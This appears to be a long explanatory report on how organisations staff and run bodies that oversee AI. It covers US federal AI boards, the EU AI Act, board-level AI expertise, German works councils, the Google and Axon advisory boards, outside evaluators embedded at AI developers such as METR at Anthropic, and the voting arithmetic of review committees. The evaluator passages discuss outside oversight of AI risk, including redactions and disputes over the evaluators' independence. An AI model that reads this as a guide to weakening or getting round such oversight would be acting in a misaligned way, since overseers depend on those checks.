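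| Security | How could an attacker or a careless user get recordings out? | Leans towards refusal, since colleagues blame it for breaches but rarely thank it for useful tools |
| Privacy | May we record these people for this purpose, and how long may we keep the recordings? | Prefers less data, even where more would make the tool safer |
| Legal | Who is liable for a wrong note, and what does the contract let the vendor do? | Puts avoiding lawsuits first |
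| Risk | What does this add to the risks we already carry? | Favours risks that fit its existing categories |
| Finance | What is the full cost, including the time staff spend checking notes? | Favours savings that appear in this year's budget |
| Personnel | How will jobs, training and the assessment of staff change? | Sees the workforce from the employer's side |
| Operations | What will clinicians do with a draft note on a busy day? | Favours speed and whatever keeps work moving |
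| Ethics | Is this acceptable to the people it affects, even if it is lawful? | Gives less weight to cost and delay |

These biases are inferences from what each job rewards, and individuals vary. A privacy officer may be keener on a scribe than the head of technology is.

People from different professional functions can want opposite things. To find out how often an AI scribe makes mistakes, a hospital's data scientist needs recordings to compare with the notes, while its privacy officer wants each recording deleted as soon as the note is finished. If both have seats on the oversight body, they might agree to keep a small sample for a month with patients' consent. If only one does, the hospital may store far more recordings than it needs or have no way to check the tool.

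Finance staff often get a seat late, although asking whether a tool saves money can change the decision. Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor 40 minutes of typing a day but adds 25 minutes of checking. The hospital saves money only if the doctor can use the remaining 15 minutes for other work, and operations staff would know whether that is realistic.

Boards of directors tend to hear about AI mainly from the technology executives who install it. *Governance of AI* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports a survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said their boards discussed AI with the chief information officer and chief technology officer. Only 27 per cent mentioned the chief financial officer, 12 per cent the head of security, and 12 per cent the head of risk.

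### Rules that name seats and rules that require competence

The rules for US federal agencies name the functions that must have seats. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the agencies, issues these rules in memos signed by its director. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required each large agency listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act to have an AI governance board. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced that memo a year later, keeping the boards but guaranteeing fewer seats.

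| | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Deputy secretary or equivalent | Same |
| Vice-chair | Chief AI officer | Same |
| Always represented | IT, cybersecurity, data, statistics, budget, legal, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, equity, personnel, procurement, agency management, customer experience, programme evaluation, programme offices that use AI | IT, cybersecurity, data, statistics, budget, legal, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
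| Represented when relevant | No such category | Personnel, procurement, agency management, customer experience, programme evaluation, programme offices that use AI |
| Inspector general | Agencies should consider a seat | No mention |
| Outside experts | Encouraged | As needed and appropriate |
| Minimum meetings | Two a year | None |

Personnel and the programme offices, which are closest to the daily work, are among the functions that lost a guaranteed seat. A programme office is surely relevant to a tool it will use, so the change may matter little for single cases. It matters more when a board writes general policy, and the memo does not specify who decides which offices are relevant. Dropping the suggested seat for the inspector general, an agency's independent watchdog, is easier to defend, for the same reason that an internal auditor should have no vote.

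Naming the functions that hold seats on a board does not ensure a balance between them. In its plan for meeting the 2024 rules, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave at least four of its board's seats to technology and data: the chief AI officer, the chief data officer, the chief information officer and a senior adviser on technology (OPM, 2024). Under the plan, a future full-time chief AI officer, who would be the board's vice-chair, would report to the chief data officer, an ordinary member.

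According to Langevin's March 2026 analysis, *Who Governs Government AI?*, the 2025 memo still governs these boards. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes a later memo on AI contracts, which directs agencies to get documentation from vendors about training, risks and test results.

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but lets deployers decide which professional functions fill the role. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The full article, in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for this work. The duty concerns people who oversee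 a particular system, so a company could meet it without having a committee.

The article does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Deployers already have a separate duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

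Two voluntary frameworks also leave the choice of seats to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, requires top management to assign responsibility and authority for AI, and requires the people doing the work to be competent through education, training or experience. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for clear, documented roles. It comes closer to a rule on composition by calling for a team with varied disciplines, experience and backgrounds to inform decisions about risk, but it does not specify which professional functions the team should include.

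A rule that names seats is easy to enforce, since an inspector can compare the list with the minutes. But an agency can comply by sending a lawyer who knows nothing about AI. A rule that requires competence suits small organisations better but is harder to check, because almost anyone can produce a training certificate. A charter can combine the two rules by stating, for each seat, the question its holder must answer and the knowledge needed to answer it.

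### Size, selection and time

A board with one seat for each function in the first table would have ten members, not counting a separate chair. Some bodies are much larger. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) lists 18 divisions, offices and other units with representatives in its AI working group.

The larger a board is, the less time each member has to discuss a case. A board that reviews four cases in two hours has 30 minutes for each. Split equally, that gives members two and a half minutes each on a board of 12 and 100 seconds each on a board of 18, with no time left for the project owner. A board of 18 can share information and agree a policy, but it will probably leave examining cases closely to a few of its members.

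Large boards also cost a lot of staff time. Suppose each of 12 members spends two hours reading about each of those four cases and then attends the meeting. That takes 120 hours a month, not far short of a full-time job. With five permanent members, and two specialists who join for each case, the total falls to 70 hours:

- permanent members: 5 × (4 × 2 + 2) = 50 hours
- specialists: 4 × 2 × (2 + 0.5) = 20 hours

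Permanent members should come from functions whose questions arise in nearly every case. For most deployers, these are probably operations, data science, security, privacy or legal, and risk. Finance, personnel and ethics can join when a case needs them, though an organisation that uses AI mainly to assess or schedule its staff should give personnel a permanent seat.

If people attend only when invited, somebody must first realise they are needed. A hospital might not invite the personnel director to discuss a scheduling tool, and then discover that the tool ranks nurses by speed. A written charter can reduce this risk by requiring, for example, someone from personnel to attend whenever a tool records or scores what individual employees do, and someone from finance whenever a contract exceeds a set amount.

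Organisations also choose between volunteers and people who review AI as part of their job. Three of the four health boards in Hadley and colleagues' study relied on volunteers, while both finance boards made the work a duty. Volunteers are likely to care about the subject, but a board of volunteers may have many enthusiasts and few people who use the tools only because their job requires it. Making the work a duty lets the organisation choose the members it needs, but it works only if managers take other work away. In the example above, a permanent member needs ten hours a month, about 6 per cent of a full-time job, and a member who has to find those hours in the evenings will start to skim the documents.

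Seniority involves a similar trade-off. Senior members can commit their departments to a decision, but they have little time and may send deputies who lack that authority. The 2024 federal memo required the full board, including the deputy secretary, to meet at least twice a year, and OPM planned to hold only the minimum two meetings. A board that meets so rarely can set policy and settle disputes, but someone below it has to review individual uses of AI.

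### Who chairs

The chair usually sets the agenda, decides when to end a discussion and chooses which specialists to call. Giving this role to the person who buys or builds the organisation's AI creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a hospital's head of technology has signed a three-year contract for an AI scribe and also chairs the review board. Six months later, nurses report errors. Suspending the scribe would make the contract look like a mistake. The chair might sincerely believe the errors are minor, put them last on the agenda and ask the vendor to explain them without inviting the nurses.

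The federal rules partly avoid this by giving the chair to a deputy secretary, who ranks above the separate functions. The vice-chair, the chief AI officer, is more of a problem. Under the 2025 memo, this officer must promote AI adoption, can also be the chief information officer, and can waive minimum safeguards for a high-impact system, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The officer must coordinate with other officials, write a risk assessment and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, but one person could still choose a system, promote its use and exempt it from a safeguard. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers combine the post with unrelated work and have little institutional support, which makes careful checking less likely.

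At the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared digital infrastructure, waiver requests go to both the agency's AI board and its chief AI officer. This is better than a decision by one person, but the two reviews aren't fully independent because the chief AI officer also co-chairs the board.

The 2025 memo also requires an independent review of high-impact systems. As Langevin describes it, the reviewer works for the agency but must not have been involved in developing the system. Taken literally, that rule excludes the engineers who built a tool but not the manager who chose to buy one. An organisation that buys most of its AI should exclude both from reviewing it.

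IBM separates the roles more clearly. Its chief privacy and trust officer and its global leader for AI ethics co-chair its AI Ethics Board, according to *Enhancing AI Governance* by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood. Neither title suggests responsibility for buying or building systems. In a hospital, the chief medical officer or chief operating officer could chair the oversight body, provided that person has no target for AI adoption.

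The head of technology should still be a member, since the other members need to know what a tool can do and what it would take to replace it. In a small organisation, the head of technology may also have to chair the board. Someone else should then chair any discussion of a system that the head of technology chose, and the head of technology should answer questions about it but not vote.

### AI experts on boards of directors

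Boards of directors also choose whether to give a seat to an AI expert. Tufford and colleagues at MSCI, which compiles stock indices and rates companies' governance, examined 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. From December 2021 to June 2025, the share of boards with at least one AI expert rose from 15 to 25 per cent. The share with an "integrated" expert, one who passed all five tests below, rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

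| Test | How a director passes |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Substantial professional or academic experience in AI; a bachelor's degree or a seat on another board does not count |
| Independence | No ties to management or to another interest, such as a controlling shareholder |
| Motivation | Owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company has a share-ownership policy for directors |
| Bandwidth | Serves on fewer than four boards |
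| Empowerment | Leads the board, or sits on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk |

The tests build on earlier research suggesting that a director who is weak in one respect will be a weaker monitor, even if strong in the others. An expert who depends on the chief executive may not challenge a bad AI project, and one without a committee seat may have little chance to challenge it.

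The 14 per cent is a share of all the boards, including the three-quarters that had no AI expert. Among boards that had one, 14 out of every 25, or 56 per cent, had an integrated expert. Tufford and colleagues conclude that most boards that have added AI expertise have not integrated it, but their own figures indicate that a slight majority have, though the 44 per cent that have not are still a large group.

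Experts failed the empowerment test most often, perhaps partly because the study's definition of empowerment doesn't list technology committees. A director who chaired one and held no other role could fail, even if that committee oversaw the company's AI. Some institutional investors who discussed the findings in April 2026 made the opposite complaint, that a director can sit on a committee without influencing it.

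The motivation test favours American companies. The investors pointed out that European companies less often pay outside directors in shares, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their oversight. About 25 per cent of US boards had an integrated expert, compared with 19 per cent in Canada and 14 per cent in Spain. The test may explain some of the gap with Europe. The figures for small markets are also unreliable because they cover few companies. Singapore had the highest share of boards with only unintegrated experts, at 36 per cent (five of 14 companies).

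MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI*, which used data from March 2024, raised the concern that companies would compete for a few experts and overload them. In the later study, few experts appeared overloaded, as most of the 286 served on only one corporate board.

The count of experts is uncertain. Three copies of the AI model GPT-5 read each director's published biographies and voted on whether the person was an expert. MSCI's analysts checked 254 biographies at random and found the model 97 per cent accurate, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about as well, because only about 2.5 per cent of the directors with biographies counted as experts. A sample of 254 would contain about six experts on average, and 97 per cent accuracy allows about eight errors. The researchers also found no biography for 21 per cent of directors and classed them all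 as non-experts.

Other counts differ widely. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a report that only 13 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a director with any AI-related expertise. Tufford and colleagues found that almost twice that share of large and medium-sized US companies had an expert who passed all five tests, though that standard should be harder to meet. The two groups of companies overlap heavily, so the difference probably comes mostly from how each study defined expertise. A trend measured by one consistent method, such as the rise from 15 to 25 per cent that MSCI reported, is more reliable than any single figure.

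Other directors may also defer to an expert and stop asking their own questions. Several of the investors thought a minimum level of AI knowledge across the board might matter more than one specialist. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* similarly reports that investors want precise descriptions of directors' technology skills but do not expect an AI expert on every board. A company can add AI knowledge without using a board seat by training its existing directors or having an independent expert brief them regularly.

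Directors' recruiting priorities suggest that specialists will remain a minority on boards. In PwC's survey of September 2026, 81 per cent of directors called alignment with the board's culture and ways of working very important in a new member, while only 27 per cent said the same of specialised expertise, such as AI, cybersecurity or sustainability. Directors rated each quality separately rather than choosing between them, and some may reasonably think that a board needs only one or two specialists.

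More than half of the same directors thought that at least one fellow director should be replaced. Of that group, 39 per cent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 per cent a year earlier, but only 36 per cent said their board considered skill gaps when planning succession.

"Culture" could mean that a candidate prepares well and argues politely, which any board needs. It could also mean that the candidate thinks like the existing members, and a board that selects for that is likely to turn away people who would question its AI plans. A nominations committee can distinguish the two by asking referees whether the candidate has ever opposed a popular proposal, and how.

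## Seats for employees, affected people and outside members

Most of the members described so far are managers or specialists whom the organisation employs. It might also want someone who knows the work from using the tool every day, someone who would be harmed if the tool went wrong, or someone independent, whom managers cannot punish for objecting. Few people meet all three descriptions. A nurse who works with an ambient scribe knows when clinicians are too busy to check a note, but the hospital pays her and decides whether to promote her. A professor from another city has little to fear from the hospital's managers, but may never have seen a ward at night.

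| Member | Knowledge of the work | Stake in the result | Independence from management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee whom a manager chooses | High | Job, workload and pay | Low |
| Elected staff representative | High for their own job, lower for others | The same, on behalf of all staff | High where the law protects the role |
| Patient or customer | Knows the service as the person receiving it | Health, money or privacy | Fairly high, unless they fear worse service |
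| Outside expert | Usually low at first | Mainly reputation | Depends on who appoints, pays and can remove them |

An organisation should settle which of these it needs before it looks for a person, because the reason affects who should do the choosing. A manager can pick someone who knows the work, but a manager who picks the independent member has already weakened that member's independence. (Some organisations also seat employees because they oppose a tool, which raises different questions.)

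### Employees and works councils

The simplest way for an oversight body to learn about the work is to invite an employee who does it. But an invited employee speaks only for herself, has no legal right to see the documents, and may stop being invited if she becomes a nuisance. Managers are also likely to choose people who already like the technology, and other employees may not regard them as representatives.

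A works council is a body elected by a workplace's employees, with rights set out in law. A right to information lets the council insist that the employer tell it about a plan. A right to consultation lets it insist on a discussion, though management still decides. A right of consent, called co-determination in Germany, lets it prevent the employer from going ahead without an agreement.

German works councils have all of these rights over AI, depending on the use. An employer that plans to introduce AI into working procedures must inform and consult the council. It needs the council's consent for a system that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour, even if nobody intends to use it that way. This includes many ordinary AI tools, because they log who did what. The law firm Covington's guide *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises companies to work out early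 whether they have to involve the council.

The right of consent is slightly weaker than a veto, although the CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers by a group for heads of personnel, calls it one. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board with an impartial chair, and the board's ruling replaces the agreement. The employer can therefore still get its tool, but later and perhaps on worse terms.

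Suppose a private German hospital wants an ambient scribe that logs how long each doctor spends correcting notes. The log would help the hospital find faults in the scribe, but it would also show which doctors are slow. The works council might consent on condition that the hospital uses the log only to improve the tool. The two sides would put this condition in a works agreement, a written contract with direct legal effect on the employment relationship. Such an agreement usually takes months to end, and companies soon replace individual products, so the CHRO Association recommends writing it for categories of AI use instead of named products.

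Since 2021, councils have also had a right to outside experts on AI at the company's expense. Only 17 per cent had used it, according to a 2025 survey reported in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). One obstacle may be disagreement with management about what counts as AI, because the definition can decide who pays for the expert. In the same survey, 28 per cent of council members reported such a disagreement, up from 22 per cent a year earlier.

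Unlike an invited employee, a works council member is elected by colleagues, has legal protection against dismissal, and is entitled to an answer from the employer. However, she represents only the existing staff of one workplace, which leaves out most of the people who could be harmed by software that screens job applicants. A council may also trade its consent to an AI tool for something unrelated, such as a better overtime deal, which could suit the staff but leave the tool's faults in place. A review board therefore still needs someone who knows the work, even where a works council exists.

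### Works councils, adoption and working conditions

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey is the most detailed recent study of how councils and managers deal with AI. Interviewers telephoned managers at 440 German companies with at least 50 employees, and council members, mostly chairs, at 233 of them. The companies were in industries with relatively high potential for AI. Among the councils, 53 per cent took part in introducing new technology and 44 per cent in monitoring its use, but only 35 per cent in planning it. Companies decide what a system will do and record during planning, so a council that joins later can often change only the details.

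These questions covered new technology in general, not AI alone. The CHRO Association misreports the first figure as the percentage of works councils that introduce AI. It adds that acceptance is higher in those cases, and employers could easily read this as a promise that involving the council will raise acceptance.

That claim is based on a correlation in the 2024 round of the survey. Companies that involved their works council also tended to involve individual employees, and this involvement was associated with greater acceptance of AI among staff. Involvement might build acceptance by removing the features that staff dislike most. But managers who get on well with their staff may also be more likely both to consult the council and to choose tools that people want. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and because every company in it had a works council, it cannot show what happens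 without one.

Most council members (62 per cent) believed that AI raised productivity, compared with 76 per cent of managers, which counts against the idea that councils simply oppose AI. Council members were also more likely than managers to think that employees' acceptance of AI was high (40 per cent compared with 25 per cent). The two groups disagreed more about the side effects, with council members somewhat more likely to expect harder work, closer scrutiny of individual performance and less freedom to make decisions.

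The evidence on working conditions comes mostly from managers, who have an incentive to describe their own decisions favourably. Among companies that used AI and reported productivity gains from it, 70 per cent said the gains reduced overtime, 47 per cent said they made work less intense, and 40 per cent said they led to staff cuts. There is no comparison group to show whether the councils contributed to any of these outcomes.

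Agreements are a more direct sign of influence because they bind the employer. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed 160 companies in both years. The number with a specific agreement on AI rose from two to 12, so most still had none.

Germany's IAB Establishment Survey of 2016 is older but does include workplaces without a works council. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average than those without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage digital technology. A plausible reason is that employees are more willing to accept machines that do heavy lifting than technology that tracks their keystrokes.

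This finding is also a correlation, and it predates generative AI. Employees may elect a council because they already fear a change, or councils may be more common in older companies that modernise slowly. Even if councils do reduce adoption, the effect could be good or bad. A council protects current employees, so it has reason to resist automation that saves the company little but eliminates many jobs. It could also delay a tool that would have made everyone's work easier.

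*Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, the Oxford Internet Institute's page for a project on German works councils, describes the effect of worker voice on AI adoption as largely unstudied. Researchers could test it better by comparing workplaces that are alike except for the strength of their councils. For example, German law entitles a council to a full-time member once a workplace has 200 employees, so they could compare workplaces just below and just above that size. There are strong practical grounds for consulting staff early, since they know things that managers don't, but there is not yet a good estimate of how much early consultation changes adoption or working conditions.

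### Patients, customers and other affected people

People outside the workforce often bear the largest risks from an AI system. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) describes a US drugstore chain that used AI to predict which neighbourhoods would be profitable. Managers realised that it would consistently recommend closing shops, and opening none, in areas with large minority and low-income populations, and they intervened to avoid cutting those residents off from medicines. A resident could have told them more, such as which shops older people could reach without a car and where the next pharmacy was.

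Candelon and colleagues want review boards to include representatives of civil society and some people known for unconventional views. They base this advice on consulting experience, and some of the companies they mention are clients of the Boston Consulting Group, where two of them work.

Selection is difficult because patients and customers are not organised groups. A hospital that asks its doctors to suggest a patient will probably get someone who likes them. A patients' organisation can nominate someone more independent, but its active members may share one illness and be unusually confident. The hospital could also draw names at random from volunteers who have used the service, which gives less experienced people a chance. None of these methods produces a person who can speak for every patient. For an ambient scribe, the hospital should particularly look for people whose speech the software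 may mishear, because an average patient would not notice that problem.

*SCOR* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025), a proposed framework for AI ethics across groups of organisations, suggests regular meetings with representatives who rotate to keep perspectives fresh. However, each new lay member may need several meetings to learn how the committee works. If two patients served overlapping two-year terms, the longer-serving one could teach the other, and neither would be the only person in the room without a professional title.

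Training can be short. A patient on the committee needs to know what the tool records, what the committee can decide, and what evidence she can ask for, but not how a language model works. A plain summary a week before each meeting would help, and so would a named person outside the project team who can answer questions.

The organisation should normally pay her. Permanent membership of the review board in the earlier example took ten hours a month, or three full working weeks a year. Few people can do that much unpaid work, and those who can are disproportionately retired or well off. Payment makes her somewhat dependent on the hospital, but a fixed fee and a fixed term, with no early removal for her opinions, would limit this.

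Even a well-paid member can be a token if the organisation advertises her presence but doesn't listen to her. Torkestani and Mansouri warn that stronger interests can take over meetings. They recommend a neutral facilitator, and minutes that give the reasons for accepting or rejecting each proposed change. They have not tested their framework in practice, and its examples are hypothetical. Still, such minutes would make tokenism easier to detect. If a committee rejected everything its patient members proposed in a year, an outsider could read the reasons and judge whether the proposals were weak or the committee wasn't interested.

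An organisation can answer some questions without giving patients or other affected people a seat. A small hospital could show 12 patients a draft consent notice for its AI scribe and ask each to explain it back. The hospital would learn more about the notice this way than from one patient's opinion in committee, and it would take a few hours. A seat is more useful when the committee must decide something that staff didn't think to ask patients about.

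### Internal, external and paired boards

An internal board, made up of employees, can get information easily because its members know whom to ask and how the organisation really works. But the managers whose projects it reviews can remove its members or close it. In 2022, Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team, effectively ending it.

An external board is harder for a company to silence than an internal one, but it takes longer to inform. It sees mainly what the company decides to show it, and important facts may be easy to miss in a long report. Its power also depends on the legal arrangement. If a company breaks a contract to follow the board's decisions, it will usually have to pay compensation rather than carry them out. A company can also punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money. Meta makes this harder by funding its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on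 Facebook and Instagram, several years ahead through a trust.

An organisation can pair an internal committee that can change a product with an external one that can criticise it. SAP, the German business software company, announced this arrangement in 2018. Executives from development, strategy and personnel sat on the internal steering committee, and an advisory panel of outside experts, including academics, worked with them to put SAP's AI principles into practice.

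Outsiders rarely have power, so it makes sense to pair an external panel with an internal committee of executives, who have power but are rarely independent. If the committee chooses what the panel sees and passes on what the panel says, however, it can keep problems from the panel and the panel's criticism from the board of directors. The external members should therefore be able to request documents themselves and take concerns straight to the board. A full external panel would be too expensive for most deployers, but one or two outsiders on the internal review board, with the same rights, would probably provide much of the benefit.

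### Two external boards that failed

Google set up its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 to advise on its development of AI. The council had eight members and, according to Candelon and colleagues, lasted eight days. Google planned only four meetings a year and expected members to work unpaid. It promised that their work would inform its use of AI, but did not make clear which projects they would look at, whom they would report to, or which executive would act on their advice.

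The appointments caused an immediate dispute. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and another, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company. Many Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google then dissolved the council.

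The quarrel over membership was a more immediate cause of the council's collapse than its design, though the design probably made the quarrel worse. Members had no clear task that would have given them a reason to stay, and Google had no agreed procedure for handling objections to an appointment. Candelon and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the design. The faults they list are real, but the council collapsed within eight days, too soon for a shortage of meetings to have caused it.

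A selection committee that included employees might have discovered the objections before the announcement. Google could also have explained what question each member was there to answer. That would not have satisfied everyone, and it shouldn't have to. If staff could remove any outsider whose politics they disliked, the council would be independent of management but not of the workforce. The case shows less about the council's power, because it closed before it could give advice and nobody learned whether Google would have followed it.

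Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, had an outside AI ethics board that worked for years before it failed. Axon appointed the first members itself. The board met formally twice a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended and travel costs. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports. The board had some influence: in 2019 it advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

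In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. Then, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a far more ambitious plan to develop Taser drones for schools, without consulting the board. Nine members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

The members had no power to delay Axon once its chief executive wanted to move quickly. The company followed their advice on face recognition but ignored it on drones. The choice of members does not seem to have been the problem, since they did the work, disagreed with each other and reached a view. Being paid by the company did not keep them quiet either.

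Resigning attracted public attention, but it also removed the critics from the company. A charter could give advisers some leverage before that point, for instance by requiring the company to wait 30 days before announcing a product that the board has opposed or has not seen, and to publish a reply to the board's advice. Candelon and colleagues go further and want review boards to have a veto and the power to make public both their recommendations and whether the company followed them. Publication is easier for a company to accept than a veto, and it would have been useful at Axon, where the board was only starting on a public report when the company made its announcement.

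### Outsiders with access instead of a seat

An organisation can also let outsiders examine its work from the inside and publish what they find, without giving them a vote. AI developers are trying this by embedding evaluators among their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long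 as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR said its report would describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Terms vary between evaluators, even at the same company:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of internal risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
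| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams as well. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair, because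 the company may not want the evaluators to meet an employee who knows about a problem.

Two METR publications from November show how much a right to redact can matter. Both came from an earlier project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and they listed important evidence that they could and could not discuss.

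The evaluators also disagreed with the company in public, which an advisory board that could speak only to management could not have done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

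Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but it also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how many redactions the safety argument alone would justify.

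The evaluators' own independence is also disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism, because Anthropic cannot recall a published report, although it can still decline to invite METR back.

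Evaluators and researchers had anticipated several of these problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also calls for several organisations with different viewpoints, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and direct access to the company's board of directors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, much as Google and Axon chose the members of their advisory boards.

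Access also achieves little if the evaluators lack time. After a security incident in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI, spending a total of six days on site. They had so much material, Mother Jones reports, that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such evaluations may have little effect if the company gives the findings little weight in its decisions.

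A deployer could copy the useful parts at a much smaller scale. A hospital could hire a statistician from a university with no ties to the scribe's vendor, give her a sample of recordings and notes that patients have agreed to share, and let her speak to any clinician she chooses. Her contract could let her publish, with redactions only to protect patients' privacy and the security of the hospital's systems. She would have no power to stop the scribe, so the review board should have to answer her report in writing within a fixed time and send the trustees a copy.

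## How the decision rule changes what a committee approves

A board's decision rule combines its members' judgements into one decision, for example by majority, by unanimity or by the chair's ruling. The rule can matter as much as who sits on the board. In this section's running example, five people approve 94 per cent of sound proposals under one rule and 33 per cent under another, even though their individual judgements are the same.

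A board can wrongly approve a use of AI that it should have stopped, such as an ambient scribe that drops allergies from patients' notes, or wrongly reject one that should have gone ahead. Wrong rejections are harder to notice, because nobody files an incident report when doctors continue to type their own notes. With the same members and evidence, a stricter decision rule reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections.

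### Five members, two rules

Suppose that each of five members judges proposals independently, voting yes on a sound proposal with probability 0.8 and on an unsound one with probability 0.3. If approval takes at least k yes votes out of n, the binomial formula gives its probability:

P(approve) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here p is the probability that one member votes yes, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For a majority vote on a sound proposal, the terms for three, four and five yes votes are:

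10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The same sum with p = 0.3 gives 0.163, so a committee that decides by majority approves 94.2 per cent of sound proposals and 16.3 per cent of unsound ones. If the vote must be unanimous, only the last term of the sum applies, and the committee approves 32.8 per cent of sound proposals and 0.2 per cent of unsound ones. If 70 out of 100 proposals are sound, switching from majority to unanimity prevents about five wrong approvals but causes 43 more wrong rejections.

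The case for voting at all goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. In the example, seven members would approve 96.7 per cent of sound proposals and 12.6 per cent of unsound ones, an improvement on both counts. But the theorem applies only when there is a right answer. If the finance and personnel directors agree on what a tool will do but disagree on whether the savings justify the job losses, extra votes may not cancel out any errors.

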